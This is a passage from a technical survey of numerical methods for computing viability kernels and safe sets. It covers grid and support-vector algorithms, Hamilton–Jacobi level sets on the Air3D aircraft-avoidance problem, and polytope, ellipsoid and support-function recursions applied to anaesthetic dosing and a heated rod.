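Here the xᵢ are grid points, yᵢ is +1 for a point labelled safe and −1 for one labelled unsafe, and k is a similarity measure that decreases with distance. Training sets most of the weights αᵢ to zero. The few points with nonzero weights, the support vectors, lie close to the boundary. A state counts as safe if f(x) ≥ −δ, where δ is a small margin.

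The recursion is still Saint-Pierre's. In each pass, the program looks for a control that makes f as large as possible at the next state, and labels the grid point safe if that state lies in the current set or close enough to it. It then trains a new classifier on the labels and repeats until they stop changing. The program can adjust all 51 controls together by following the slope of f upward. *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines* (2007) presents this as the way to keep the computation from growing exponentially with the number of controls.

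Using support vectors reduces storage by less than it reduces the number of points stored. In slides for the same 2006 workshop, Chapel and Deffuant report 19 support vectors for a two-dimensional grid of 2,601 points and 347 for a four-dimensional grid of 194,481. Each support vector needs eight bytes per coordinate and eight for its weight, so the four-dimensional classifier takes about 14 kilobytes, against 24 for a table with one bit per grid point. In two dimensions the table is smaller. The larger gain is that the program can work out a safe control from f while running, so it doesn't need a table of controls like the one that took up 4.2 gigabytes for the racing cars.

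### Why training still needs a grid

The program labels individual points by testing them, and the classifier only interpolates between those labels. If the tested points are far apart, the labels don't determine where the boundary lies between them. The convergence result for this method therefore requires the grid spacing to go to zero, as Saint-Pierre's does.

Chapel and Deffuant used only the training points near the current boundary, since a state deep inside the set can't leave it in one pass. They tested this on a population x with growth rate y, where x' = xy, y' = u, and u lies between −c and c. The population must stay between a and b. As with the braking car, the kernel has a formula: y must lie between −√(2c ln(x/a)) and √(2c ln(b/x)), so that growth or decline can stop in time.

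In two dimensions, the method trained on at most 234 of the 2,601 grid points, and in four dimensions on 51,370 of the 194,481. Chapel and Deffuant compare this to solving a problem with one fewer dimension. The counts are consistent with this, since with n dimensions and m grid points per axis, the training sets contain about 5mⁿ⁻¹ points in both cases. However, the four-dimensional test was easy because two of its variables never change.

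Training also takes a lot of computation, which grows roughly with the square of the number of examples. Even with only the examples near the boundary, it grows like m²ⁿ⁻², which is faster than the full grid grows when there are more than two state variables.

The smooth boundary can also cut off safe corners or include unsafe ones, so the plain method does not guarantee which way it errs. Chapel and Deffuant later developed inner and outer versions for the related problem of reaching a target within a time limit (*Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines*). Both versions are still trained on a grid.

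### Other attempts of the period

Maidens and colleagues cite work by Bonneuil (2006) that used simulated annealing instead of a grid. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. In a test on a chain of ten integrators, where each variable is the rate of change of the one before, the method took 22 minutes to find a single point on the kernel's boundary.

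That may be acceptable for a few particular states, but mapping the whole boundary, a nine-dimensional surface, would take far longer. Computing a thousand points would take 15 days and give about two points per dimension. Ten points per dimension would take about 42,000 years on the same machine.

Coquelin, Martin and Munos (2007), in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Viability Problems*, stored a value at each of 200,000 random points. The value is γ^τ, where τ is the longest time any control can keep the state in K and γ is a number between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly on the kernel, where τ is infinite. Between the sample points, the program averages the values at the three nearest points.

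The main example was a wastewater tank with four state variables, in which too much fatty acid kills the bacteria that do the cleaning. The only control switches the flow through the tank on or off. The computation took 163 seconds on a 1.8 GHz computer. It ran for 500 steps of 0.005 time units, so in effect it found a finite-horizon kernel, the set of states from which the system can remain viable for 2.5 time units. In four dimensions, 200,000 points is only about 21 per axis, and halving the spacing would take 3.2 million points.

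### Trees, graphics processors and sharper boundaries

Later versions of the grid algorithm use the points or the hardware more efficiently. Viabilitree, a tool listed by the French research institute Irstea, stores the set in a kd-tree, which divides the state space into boxes that can be small near the boundary and large elsewhere. The number of small boxes still grows with the area of the boundary, roughly as mⁿ⁻¹.

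Interval analysis, which computes with ranges of numbers, gives stronger assurance. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, use it to compute guaranteed inner and outer bounds on the kernel. But Mullier, Chapoutot and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2016), in *Towards a viability kernel computation in higher dimensions with interval analysis*, judged that method unsuitable for more than two state variables.

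Graphics processors suit the grid algorithm well because they can test many points at once. Brias, Mathias and Deffuant (2016), in *Accelerating viability kernel computation with CUDA architecture*, report speeds up to 20 times those of an ordinary processor. They consider the method practical for problems with 4 to 7 dimensions, and computed kernels in up to six dimensions for fisheries that catch unwanted species along with the intended one. With 20 points per axis, each added state variable multiplies the number of grid points by 20, so a 20-fold speedup allows one more variable in the same computing time.

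Describing the boundary more accurately allows a coarser grid, which saves more computation. In *Approximating Backstop Viability Kernels*, Deffuant, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of drawing the boundary from a grid with m points per axis. If each state takes the label of its nearest grid point, the error shrinks like 1/m. With recursive simplex stars, which build the boundary from flat pieces, the error shrinks like 1/m² under suitable conditions. For an error of 1% of the axis, that could mean 10 points per axis instead of 100, although such a coarse grid would miss any gap narrower than a tenth of the axis.

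The table compares these refinements at that accuracy, with the unknown constants in the error rates set to 1. Each entry is a number of points or the equivalent amount of work.

| Method | n = 4 | n = 6 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 100 points per axis | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| Only points near the boundary | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Full grid on a processor 20 times faster | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
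| Boundary with error 1/m², 10 points per axis | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

Working near the boundary or using a faster processor divides the computing time by 20 here, but each additional state variable still multiplies it by 100. The sharper boundary lowers that multiplier to 10, which halves the exponent, though computing time still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

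## Two aircraft on a collision course: Hamilton–Jacobi level sets

Level-set methods store the value function V at each grid point, and the sign of V marks the safe states. Because V changes gradually, a program can locate the edge of the safe set between grid points. If V is 0.3 at one point and −0.1 at the next, the edge lies about three quarters of the way from the first to the second.

In the usual test problem, Air3D, one aircraft tries to avoid colliding with a second, whatever the second aircraft does. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) solved it on a grid in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* and compared the result with a known solution.

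### One small step of dynamic programming

Let l(x) be the safety margin of the state x, usually its distance from the edge of K, taken as positive inside K and negative outside. In the running example, l(x) = 1 − |x|. The score of a trajectory is its smallest margin between time t and a final time T, and V(x, t) is the highest score any control can achieve from state x at time t. No motion remains at time T, so V(x, T) = l(x).

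At an earlier time, consider a short step h. The smallest margin on the whole trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin on the rest of the trajectory, so

V(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x + h f(x, u), t + h) }.

For small h, the value at the next state is about V + h(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u)), where ∇V is the list of slopes of V along each axis. The control affects only the last term. Its largest possible value, H = max over u of ∇V·f(x, u), is the Hamiltonian, the fastest rate at which the control can raise V by moving the state. Subtracting V from both sides gives

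0 = min{ l − V, h(∂V/∂t + H) }.

The smaller of two numbers is zero when one of them is zero and the other is not negative. Dividing the second number by h does not change that, so the result is the Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality, which Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write as

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V = l at time T.

Where the first term is zero, the worst moment is still to come, and V stays constant along the best trajectory. Where the second term is zero, the worst moment is now. The second term also keeps V from rising above l. Without it, V would depend only on the final state, and an aircraft that flew through another would count as safe once it came out on the far side.

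Mitchell and colleagues use an equivalent form, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0. They derive it by giving the opponent an extra input that can freeze the motion at the worst moment. In this form ∂V/∂t is never negative, so lengthening the horizon can only enlarge the unsafe set.

The solution also provides a controller. A safety filter can allow any control while V is positive and, when V reaches zero, switch to the control that attains the maximum in H.

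### The running example in closed form

For x' = x + cu, write s = T − t for the time remaining. A state with |x| ≤ c can stay where it is, so its smallest margin is the present one. From x > c, the best control is u = −1, which still lets the state drift out to c + (x − c)eˢ, where the margin is smallest. By symmetry,

V = 1 − |x| for |x| ≤ c,

V = 1 − c − (|x| − c)eˢ for |x| > c.

Setting the second line to zero gives the finite-horizon edge found earlier, |x| = c + (1 − c)e⁻ˢ, which is about 0.525 for c = 0.5 and s = 3.

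Substitution confirms the formula. Here H = x ∂V/∂x + c|∂V/∂x|.

- For x > c, ∂V/∂t = (x − c)eˢ and ∂V/∂x = −eˢ, so H = −(x − c)eˢ and the first term of the inequality is zero. The second term is l − V = (x − c)(eˢ − 1), which is not negative.
- For 0 < x < c, V does not change with time and its slope is −1, so the first term is c − x, which is positive. The second term is zero because V = l.

With n independent copies, V is the smallest of the n one-dimensional values, so this formula provides an exact test in any dimension.

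The slope of V outside [−c, c] is −eˢ, which is about −20 for a horizon of 3, −148 for 5 and −22,000 for 10. With c = 0.5 and a horizon of 3, V falls from 1 at the centre to 0.5 at the kernel's edge, and then to −9.5 at x = 1. Nearly all of the variation in V is therefore among unsafe states, and an approximation with an error of 5% of V's range could have the wrong sign at the kernel's edge. This makes it hard to fit a curve or a network to V, and longer horizons make it harder.

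Some level-set programs periodically rebuild V so that its slope is close to 1 again. Mitchell (2004) notes in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* that this rebuilding shifts the edge slightly and destroys the values away from the edge, which some controllers need.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

V has kinks at x = 0 and x = ±c, where its slope jumps. The equation contains the slope, so it isn't defined in the ordinary sense at these points. If we ignored these points, the equation would have too many solutions.

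The margin l(x) = 1 − |x| illustrates this. It is the distance to the nearer end of K, so it is zero at both ends and satisfies 1 − |l'| = 0 wherever it has a derivative. A zigzag that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 0.5 at −0.5, falls back to 0 at the centre, then repeats also meets both conditions. Adding more teeth gives infinitely many such functions, but only l is the distance.

Viscosity solutions, which Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in the 1980s, must also satisfy a condition at the kinks. The condition applies to every smooth function φ that touches V at a kink, with φ's slopes replacing V's in the equation. The left-hand side must then be zero or more if φ lies above V nearby, and zero or less if φ lies below it. Where V is smooth, any φ that touches it has the same slopes at that point, so the two inequalities together give the equation itself.

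The zigzag fails at its central valley, where a horizontal line touches it from below. The line has slope 0, so the left-hand side is 1, which is greater than zero. The true distance has only a peak and no valley. Any smooth function touching the peak from above has a slope between −1 and 1 there, so the left-hand side is never negative.

The formula for the running example also passes. A smooth function touching V from above at x = c has zero time derivative and a slope p between −eˢ and −1. Since p is negative, H = pc + c|p| = 0, and l − V is also zero. No smooth function can touch this kink from below.

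The viscosity solution is named after another way of selecting it, which is to add a small diffusion term δΔV, like the viscosity of a fluid, that smooths out the kinks. As δ goes to zero, the smooth solutions approach the viscosity solution. Molu (2025), in *LevelSetPy*, quotes Crandall and Lions's bound on the difference, k√δ for some constant k.

### Six variables reduced to three

In Air3D, each aircraft flies at constant speed and can only turn, so its state has three variables, two for position and one for heading. Two aircraft together have six variables, but a collision depends only on where they are relative to each other. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use coordinates attached to the evader, the aircraft under control. The pursuer is x₁ ahead of the evader and x₂ to its left, and its heading differs by x₃. With 100 points per axis, the change of coordinates reduces the grid from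 10¹² points to a million.

With both speeds equal to v, the dynamics are

x₁' = −v + v cos x₃ + a x₂,

x₂' = v sin x₃ − a x₁,

x₃' = b − a,

where a is the evader's turning rate and b the pursuer's. The terms with a x₂ and a x₁ appear because the coordinates turn with the evader. In the test, v = 5, both turning rates lie between −1 and 1, and a collision means coming within 5 units. The tightest turn therefore has a radius of 5, the same as the collision distance. The margin is l = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5.

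A real pilot in the other aircraft is unlikely to be hostile. The model treats b as a worst-case disturbance because the evader cannot know what the other pilot will do. The Hamiltonian becomes a maximum over a of a minimum over b. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the slopes of V,

H = −p₁v + p₁v cos x₃ + p₂v sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|.

The first three terms describe straight flight. The fourth is the evader's gain from turning at full rate in the direction given by the sign of p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃. The last is what the pursuer takes away by turning at full rate in its best direction. Since a and b appear in separate terms, which pilot chooses first doesn't matter.

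The unsafe set starts as a cylinder of radius 5 and grows a bulge in front of the evader. Mitchell found that the set stops growing after about 2.6 time units, so a computation over a finite horizon gives the kernel for all time, unlike in the running example.

Air3D is a good test because its solution is known independently. A. W. Merz solved it in 1972 as "the game of two identical cars", with the pursuer at the origin. Mitchell reworked the solution with the evader at the origin, which is not a mirror image of Merz's case. He then generated 238,597 points on the true boundary.

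Mitchell and colleagues also applied the method to recorded flights over northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, they treated each one in turn as the evader and checked whether the other was in its unsafe set. In one case, a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco conflicted with one from Anchorage to Los Angeles until a controller ordered the first to descend. In about 1,600 such examples, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

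### Upwind differences, dissipation and the time step

A level-set program starts with V = l at the final time and steps backward. In the running example, the best control from x > c still lets the state drift outward at speed x − c. One time step h earlier, the value at x is therefore the present value slightly further out, at x + (x − c)h. If the grid spacing is Δx, the program can estimate it from x and its outer neighbour:

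new V(x) = (1 − λ)V(x) + λV(x + Δx), with λ = (x − c)h/Δx.

This is upwind differencing, which takes the slope on the side the information comes from. Here that is the outer side, where the state is heading. The slope on the inner side would depend on states that the trajectory never passes through.

The formula also shows why the time step has a limit. If λ is at most 1, the new value is a weighted average of two old ones, so errors cannot grow. If λ is more than 1, one of the weights is negative, and small errors grow from step to step. The state may therefore cross at most one grid cell per time step, which is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition. In several dimensions, Molu gives it as h(α₁/Δx₁ + α₂/Δx₂ + …) < 1, where αᵢ is the greatest speed along axis i.

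For Air3D with about 100 points per axis, this limits h to roughly 0.005, so a horizon of 2.6 takes about 500 steps. Mitchell used half the limit, which doubles the number of steps. Halving the grid spacing also halves the time step, so in three dimensions it multiplies the work by 16 rather than 8.

In Air3D, the upwind side is not known in advance, because the best turns depend on the slopes of V. At a kink, the left and right slopes can even lead to opposite turns. The usual remedy is the Lax–Friedrichs scheme, which uses the average of the left slope p⁻ and the right slope p⁺ and adds a smoothing term:

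H(x, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + ½ Σ αᵢ(pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻).

The second term has the sign needed for stepping backward from T. With the simplest difference formulas, this artificial dissipation is a diffusion of strength αᵢΔxᵢ/2, the same kind of term used to define viscosity solutions. It vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

According to *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods*, the manual of the standard software, too little dissipation makes the computation unstable, while too much rounds off sharp corners of the unsafe set and can make the set too small. The manual recommends erring towards too much.

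More accurate schemes estimate each slope from more than two points. Mitchell and colleagues use one called WENO, which combines several estimates where V is smooth and relies on the least oscillating ones near a kink. In the manual's timings, WENO takes 20 times as long to compute slopes as the simplest differences do.

### Errors and run times

Mitchell's test measures |V| at the known boundary points, where it should be zero. The grid covers 26 units in x₁, 20 in x₂ and a full turn in x₃. The table gives the results for the WENO scheme, with point counts worked out from the grid dimensions.

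| Points along x₁ | Total points | Cell size | Mean error | Largest error | Largest error in cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 102,000 | 0.51 | 0.013 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 788,000 | 0.26 | 0.0040 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| 160 | 3.2 million | 0.16 | 0.0019 | 0.21 | 1.27 |

The mean error is at most 2.5% of a cell and falls quickly. The largest error, which matters more for safety, is about a whole cell and falls more slowly than the cell size. At the rate in the table, halving the largest error takes about 2.8 times as many points per axis, or over 20 times as many points in all and about 60 times the work. With the simplest differences, the mean error is close to a whole cell and the largest is more than two cells, mostly around the sharp edge at the front of the bulge.

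The errors in the table are in units of V, so they approximate the error in the edge's position only where the slope of V is close to 1. The position error is smaller than the listed value where V is steeper and larger where V is flatter.

Mitchell's free MATLAB package made this method widely available. *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods* dates the first version to July 2004. According to its manual, computing the Air3D result takes "only a few billion compute cycles".

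Molu's Python package, LevelSetPy, runs the same kind of scheme on a GPU. It solved Air3D in 31 seconds, compared with 129 seconds for its CPU version and 135 for the MATLAB package. On a small two-dimensional problem, the GPU was slower (15 seconds, compared with 3.5 on the CPU) because there was too little computation to make up for the time spent moving data.

In the running example, level sets are far more accurate than Saint-Pierre's thickened algorithm on the same grid. With 100 cells across K and a horizon of 5, the simple upwind scheme puts the edge at 0.5035, while the thickened algorithm can do no better than 0.67. The example favors the upwind scheme because V is made of straight pieces, on which the scheme's finite differences are exact. The scheme also lacks the guarantee that sufficient thickening provides.

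### Why the error can have either sign

Mitchell and colleagues state that their schemes aim for the most accurate answer rather than a guaranteed over-approximation of the unsafe set, so the error "may be of either sign". The running example has errors in both directions. With 100 cells, the longest stable time step for a top speed of 1.5 is 1/75. Each step moves the state in a straight line, which slightly understates its accelerating drift outward. For a horizon of 3, the computed edge is therefore 0.5254 instead of 0.5249, and the states in between are false-safe. Lax–Friedrichs dissipation has the opposite effect here, because it lowers V at the kink at x = c and so pulls the edge inward.

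In more dimensions, the direction of the error depends on the local shape of the unsafe set, so one computed set can contain errors in both directions. At a corner where the unsafe set points outward, V looks like the larger of two sloping planes, which meet in a valley. Smoothing raises V in the valley, so the computation wrongly marks the tip of the corner as safe. At an inward notch, V looks like the smaller of two planes, which meet in a ridge. Smoothing lowers V along the ridge, so the computation marks some safe states as unsafe.

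The user's own shortcuts can add to this. If a program checks only some of the opponent's inputs and misses the worst one, it overestimates H and computes an unsafe set that is too small.

Refining the grid reduces these errors, but *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to predict when a grid is fine enough, and that kinks cause errors even with WENO schemes.

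Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Value Functions*, ran a standard solver on a car avoiding a round obstacle and on a version of Air3D in which only the evader turns. In both cases, a grid spacing of 0.3 gave a smaller unsafe set than a spacing of 0.03, so the coarse grid probably labels some unsafe states as safe.

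Their own method computes a lower and an upper bound on V for each whole cell. The lower bound is based on the worst state in the cell and the worst cell that the next step could reach, and the upper bound on the best of each. A cell is safe if its lower bound is positive. It is unsafe if its upper bound is zero or less, provided the program has tried every possible control. The program splits the undecided cells in half and repeats, so small cells accumulate along the boundary.

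However, their infinite-horizon formula multiplies the future value by a factor γ below 1 at every step, so V never exceeds γ times its maximum over all states. The maximum of the exact solution therefore cannot be positive, and the test for safety can never succeed. Without the factor, the cell bounds still work over a fixed number of steps and give a finite-horizon kernel. Even then, they cover only the moments the model samples, which are up to 0.6 time units apart, and not the flight between them.

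### How many dimensions are practical

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues described computations in one to three dimensions as fast enough for interactive use, and those in four or five as slow but feasible with enough memory. In 2020, Bansal and Tomlin gave a similar limit of five dimensions for direct use. They mention attempts at seven dimensions on very coarse grids, where numerical errors build up quickly.

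Those grids must be coarse because memory is limited. Storing one copy of V on a five-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis takes 80 gigabytes. In seven dimensions, the same memory allows only about 27 points per axis. On an axis as long as x₁ in Air3D, neighbouring points would then be one unit apart, which is a fifth of the collision distance.

Faster hardware has not raised this limit much. On Air3D, Molu's graphics processor was 4.4 times as fast as the MATLAB package and needed the same storage, but adding one state variable at 100 points per axis requires a speedup of 100 times. Brias and colleagues reached six dimensions, but with grids that store only a yes or no at each point.

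Level-set programs can also keep only the points near the edge of the set, which saves one dimension, as it does in the grid algorithm. This requires rebuilding V, which Mitchell reports takes a quarter to a half of the running time.

Solving problems in much higher dimensions means giving up the full grid. Some methods split the system into parts or use the Hopf formula, which applies to special Hamiltonians, and others train a neural network to solve the same Hamilton–Jacobi equation. *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) replaces the grid with random samples.

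Their method starts from the equation with a small diffusion term, (δ/2)ΔV. For the particular Hamiltonian H = ½|∇V|², the substitution ω = exp(−V/δ) turns this nonlinear equation into the heat equation, whose solution is an average over a bell curve. With s for the time remaining,

V(x) = −δ log E[ exp(−l(y)/δ) ],

where y is a random point with mean x and variance δs in each coordinate. The program draws N such points and averages. It can do this for one state at a time, so it stores N·n numbers instead of 100ⁿ. For n = 45 and a million samples, that is 45 million numbers instead of 10⁹⁰.

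Realistic Hamiltonians don't have this form. The method therefore approximates H locally by a multiple of |∇V|², solves the resulting heat equation, updates the multiple from the new slopes, and repeats. Molu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is generally not the true solution of the equation with diffusion. They bound the error, but the bound is looser where the multiple varies rapidly from place to place.

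On two-player pursuit games small enough to solve on a grid, the relative error against the grid solution was between 0.03 and 0.20. This is much less accurate than a good grid solution, and the errors are largest near part of the boundary, where V is steepest.

The sampling error shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension, but it depends strongly on δ. If l has a constant slope of 1 and one time unit remains, the variance of a single sample divided by the squared mean is e^(1/δ) − 1. For δ = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10⁸, so a reliable average needs hundreds of millions of samples. Increasing δ reduces the number of samples needed but blurs the solution more.

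The largest single game in their tests has 45 dimensions and involves several rockets. The repeated updates settled almost completely, but they may have settled on the wrong function, and there is no grid solution to check against. Another test applies the method to 100,000 starlings under attack by a predator, with a separate value function for each flock instead of one for the whole group.

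## Anaesthetic dosing and a heated rod: polytopes, ellipsoids and support vectors

A program can store the safe set as a geometric shape instead of as values on a grid, and carry that shape backward in time. Maidens and colleagues did this for a six-variable model of an anaesthetic in a child's body and a 20-variable model of a heated rod. Both models have too many variables for a fine grid. The shape-based algorithms avoid the grid, but they require linear dynamics and convex limits on the state and the control.

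### A recursion on whole sets

Saint-Pierre's algorithm checks each grid point for a surviving successor. Maidens and colleagues apply the same rule to all states at once. Let Reach(S) be the set of states from which some control leads into S in one time step. Then

K₀ = K, Kⱼ₊₁ = K ∩ Reach(Kⱼ),

and Kⱼ contains the states that can stay in K for j steps. Each pass intersects with the original K rather than with the latest set. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but K has a simpler description and carries no errors from earlier passes.

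Level-set programs can compute the unsafe states and take the complement. Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019) point out in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* that shape methods cannot easily do the same, because the shapes that scale well are convex and the outside of a convex set is not. The kernel itself is convex if the system is linear and its limits are convex. In that case, if two starting states can stay in K, so can any state on the line between them, using the same mixture of the two controls.

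For linear dynamics, where the next state is Ax + Bu, a state x belongs to Reach(S) if Ax + Bu lies in S for some control u in U. This gives

Reach(S) = A⁻¹(S ⊕ (−BU)).

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. Each pass therefore requires a Minkowski sum, a linear map and an intersection.

In the running example with c = 0.5 and a time step of 0.1, one step multiplies the state by 1.105, and the control can add up to 0.053 in either direction. Starting from K = [−1, 1], the Minkowski sum gives [−1.053, 1.053]. The linear map divides this by 1.105 to give [−0.952, 0.952], and intersecting with K changes nothing. With n copies, every set in the recursion is a cube.

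A program for general systems needs a description of convex sets that supports all three operations. It can store a polytope as a list of facets, with one inequality for each flat side, or as a list of vertices, and an ellipsoid as a centre and a matrix. It can also represent a convex set by its support function σ(ℓ), the largest value of ℓ·x over the set, which measures how far the set extends in the direction ℓ.

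| Description | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope, by facets | exact | requires the vertices | exact |
| Polytope, by vertices | exact | exact | requires the facets |
| Ellipsoid | exact | approximate | approximate |
| Support function | exact | exact | exact, but requires an optimisation |

### Motion between time steps

The recursion checks the state only at the end of each time step, so a continuously moving system could leave K and return between checks. If M is the greatest speed in K, the state can move at most ρM during a step of length ρ. Maidens and colleagues therefore run the recursion on a smaller set, the states in K that are at least ρM from its edge. A system in this set at one check cannot leave K before the next. With exact operations, the result is an inner approximation of the finite-horizon kernel, and it approaches that kernel as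 ρ goes to zero, apart from possible differences at the boundary.

In the running example with ρ = 0.1, M is 1.5, so K shrinks to [−0.85, 0.85]. After 30 steps, the edge of the computed set is at 0.517, while the exact kernel for a horizon of 3 ends at 0.525. The initial margin of 0.15 has shrunk to a gap of 0.008 because the dynamics pull the edge towards 0.5 wherever it starts.

However, this set still extends past the true kernel's edge at 0.5. So an inner approximation of a finite-horizon kernel can contain false-safe states if the system has to run longer than the horizon. The set becomes controlled invariant only if the recursion reaches a point where another pass leaves the set unchanged.

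The margin also depends on how one measures distance. With 20 copies, the greatest speed is still 1.5 measured coordinate by coordinate, but 6.7 in Euclidean length. The Euclidean margin for ρ = 0.1 is then 0.67, which leaves a cube of half-width 0.33. That cube fills only about 1/4,000 of the true kernel, and no later pass can enlarge it.

### Exact polytopes

The three algorithms share a two-dimensional test, the double integrator, in which the control sets the acceleration of a point on a line. The position and velocity must stay within 0.5 of zero, and the acceleration within 0.3. With a time step of 0.1, the polytope recursion stopped changing within 16 steps and returned the exact kernel for the discrete-time system, a polygon with 34 vertices, in 1.65 seconds.

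The program computes intersections from facets and Minkowski sums from vertices, so it must convert between the two in every pass, which is difficult in higher dimensions. The sum of two polytopes with p and q vertices can also have up to pq vertices. The conversions and the growth in vertices make the method infeasible above four dimensions.

The two lists can differ greatly in length. In 20 dimensions, the cube [−c, c]ⁿ has 40 facets and 1,048,576 vertices. The set of available controls is also a cube, so a program that adds every vertex of one to every vertex of the other forms about 10¹² points to find the roughly one million vertices of the next cube. The 2018 paper *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* warns that methods based on vertices become hardly manageable as the dimension grows.

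### Ellipsoids of fixed size

An ellipsoid in 20 dimensions takes 230 numbers to describe, 20 for its centre and 210 for its symmetric matrix, however many steps the recursion runs. But the intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. In *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets*, Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012) replace the intersection at every step with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. They repeat the whole computation for several directions, each of which gives a different ellipsoid, and take the union.

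On a double integrator whose K was a disc, the error was 8.7% with 13 time steps and 2.4% with 377. Shorter steps reduce the ρM margin but add intersections, each of which can lose part of the set. In this test the smaller margin mattered more, although going from 89 steps to 144 did not reduce the error.

For a four-variable aircraft model, computing the ellipsoids took 10 minutes, while a level-set program took 5.5 hours. Kaynama and colleagues also applied the method to a seven-variable model of a patient's response to rocuronium, a muscle relaxant, over a 30-minute operation. The computation took 15 minutes, but 15 of the 30 directions gave an empty ellipsoid.

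In the comparison by Maidens and colleagues, ellipsoids took 105 seconds for 5 directions and 280 seconds for 20, far longer than the exact polytopes. The problems were slightly different, because K was a square for the polytopes and a disc for the ellipsoids. Still, there is little reason to use ellipsoids in two dimensions.

### Support vectors

The support function of an intersection comes from a small optimisation:

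σ of (X ∩ Y) at ℓ = the minimum over w of σ_X(ℓ − w) + σ_Y(w).

For X = [−1, 1], Y = [−0.5, 2] and ℓ = 1, the minimum is at w = 0 and equals 1, the right-hand end of the intersection. Any other w gives a larger value. An optimiser that stops early therefore overestimates how far the set extends, which is harmless for an outer approximation.

Applying this rule pass by pass would take a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Maidens and colleagues instead write the whole recursion as one convex optimisation for each direction, with n unknowns per time step. The minimum gives a half-space that contains the kernel and touches it, and the solution gives a point where they touch, called a support vector. The intersection of the half-spaces for all the chosen directions is an outer polytope, which contains the kernel, and the convex hull of the support vectors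 is an inner polytope, which lies inside it.

For the double integrator with a disc as K, this took 28 seconds for 5 directions and 56 seconds for 20. Using more directions improves the accuracy. If the kernel were a disc, a regular pentagon inside it would fill 76% of its area, and a regular 20-sided polygon would fill 98%.

Maidens and colleagues then timed all three methods on chains of integrators with up to about 40 variables. The run times for ellipsoids and support vectors appeared to grow only polynomially. But each run computed a single ellipsoid, or 2n support vectors along the coordinate axes, so the comparison measures how run time grows when the description stays short, without holding accuracy fixed.

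### What a short description leaves out

The cube [−c, c]ⁿ shows how much accuracy can be lost. The largest ellipsoid inside it is a ball. With support vectors along the axes, the optimiser may return any point on each face. If it returns the centres, the inner polytope is their convex hull, which fills 1/n! of the cube's volume. The table gives the shares of the volume that the ball and this polytope fill.

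| n | Facets | Vertices | Share filled by the largest ball | Share filled by the hull of face centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 52% | 17% |
| 6 | 12 | 64 | 8% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.25% | 3 parts in 10 million |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 2.5 parts in 100 million | 4 parts in 10¹⁹ |

The shares are this small because both sets leave out states well inside the kernel. With c = 0.5 and n = 20, the kernel extends to 0.5 in every coordinate, but the ball excludes the state with every coordinate at 0.12, and the hull of face centres excludes the state with every coordinate at 0.03. A safety filter based on either set would override the ordinary controller almost all the time.

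Taking a union of ellipsoids helps little. None of them can be larger than the ball, so filling even 1% of the 20-dimensional cube would take at least 400,000. The outer polytope from the same 40 axis directions is exactly the cube, so the same optimisations can give inner and outer results of very different quality.

### The anaesthetic and the rod

The drug model describes propofol in an 11-year-old child weighing 35 kilograms. Three variables are drug concentrations in different parts of the body, and three more represent a half-minute delay in the infusion. The pump can deliver between 0 and 200 micrograms per kilogram per minute. K is an ellipsoid that limits the main concentration to between 1 and 6 and bounds the other variables. Maidens and colleagues wanted to know from which starting concentrations the pump could keep the variables within these limits throughout a 90-minute operation.

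They used 18 directions, and the computation took 693 seconds. Starting states with little of the drug in the slowest tissues were outside the kernel, because these tissues keep absorbing the drug from the rest of the body and the pump's limited rate cannot replace it fast enough. The result supports giving a large initial dose before limiting the rate. Maidens and colleagues also propose using the kernel as an alarm, so that the system switches to a fallback mode when the patient's state leaves the kernel.

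The state of the rod model is the temperature at 20 points along a rod with a heater at one end. K is a ball of radius 10 around the state in which every temperature is 10. One point can be at 0 or 20 if all the others are at 10, but if all 20 temperatures differ from 10 by the same amount, that amount can be at most 2.2. The computation used 120 directions and took 425 seconds.

The rod took less time to compute than the drug model, despite having more than three times as many variables, because its horizon was much shorter. Each direction required an optimisation over 400 unknowns for the rod, which had 20 time steps, and over 2,160 for the drug model, which had 360.

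Maidens and colleagues show the rod's inner and outer polytopes projected onto several pairs of temperatures. The polytopes look close for neighbouring points such as 1 and 2, but less close for points 1 and 10. All the sampled directions lay in the planes of neighbouring pairs, so the close agreement there does not extend to the whole set.

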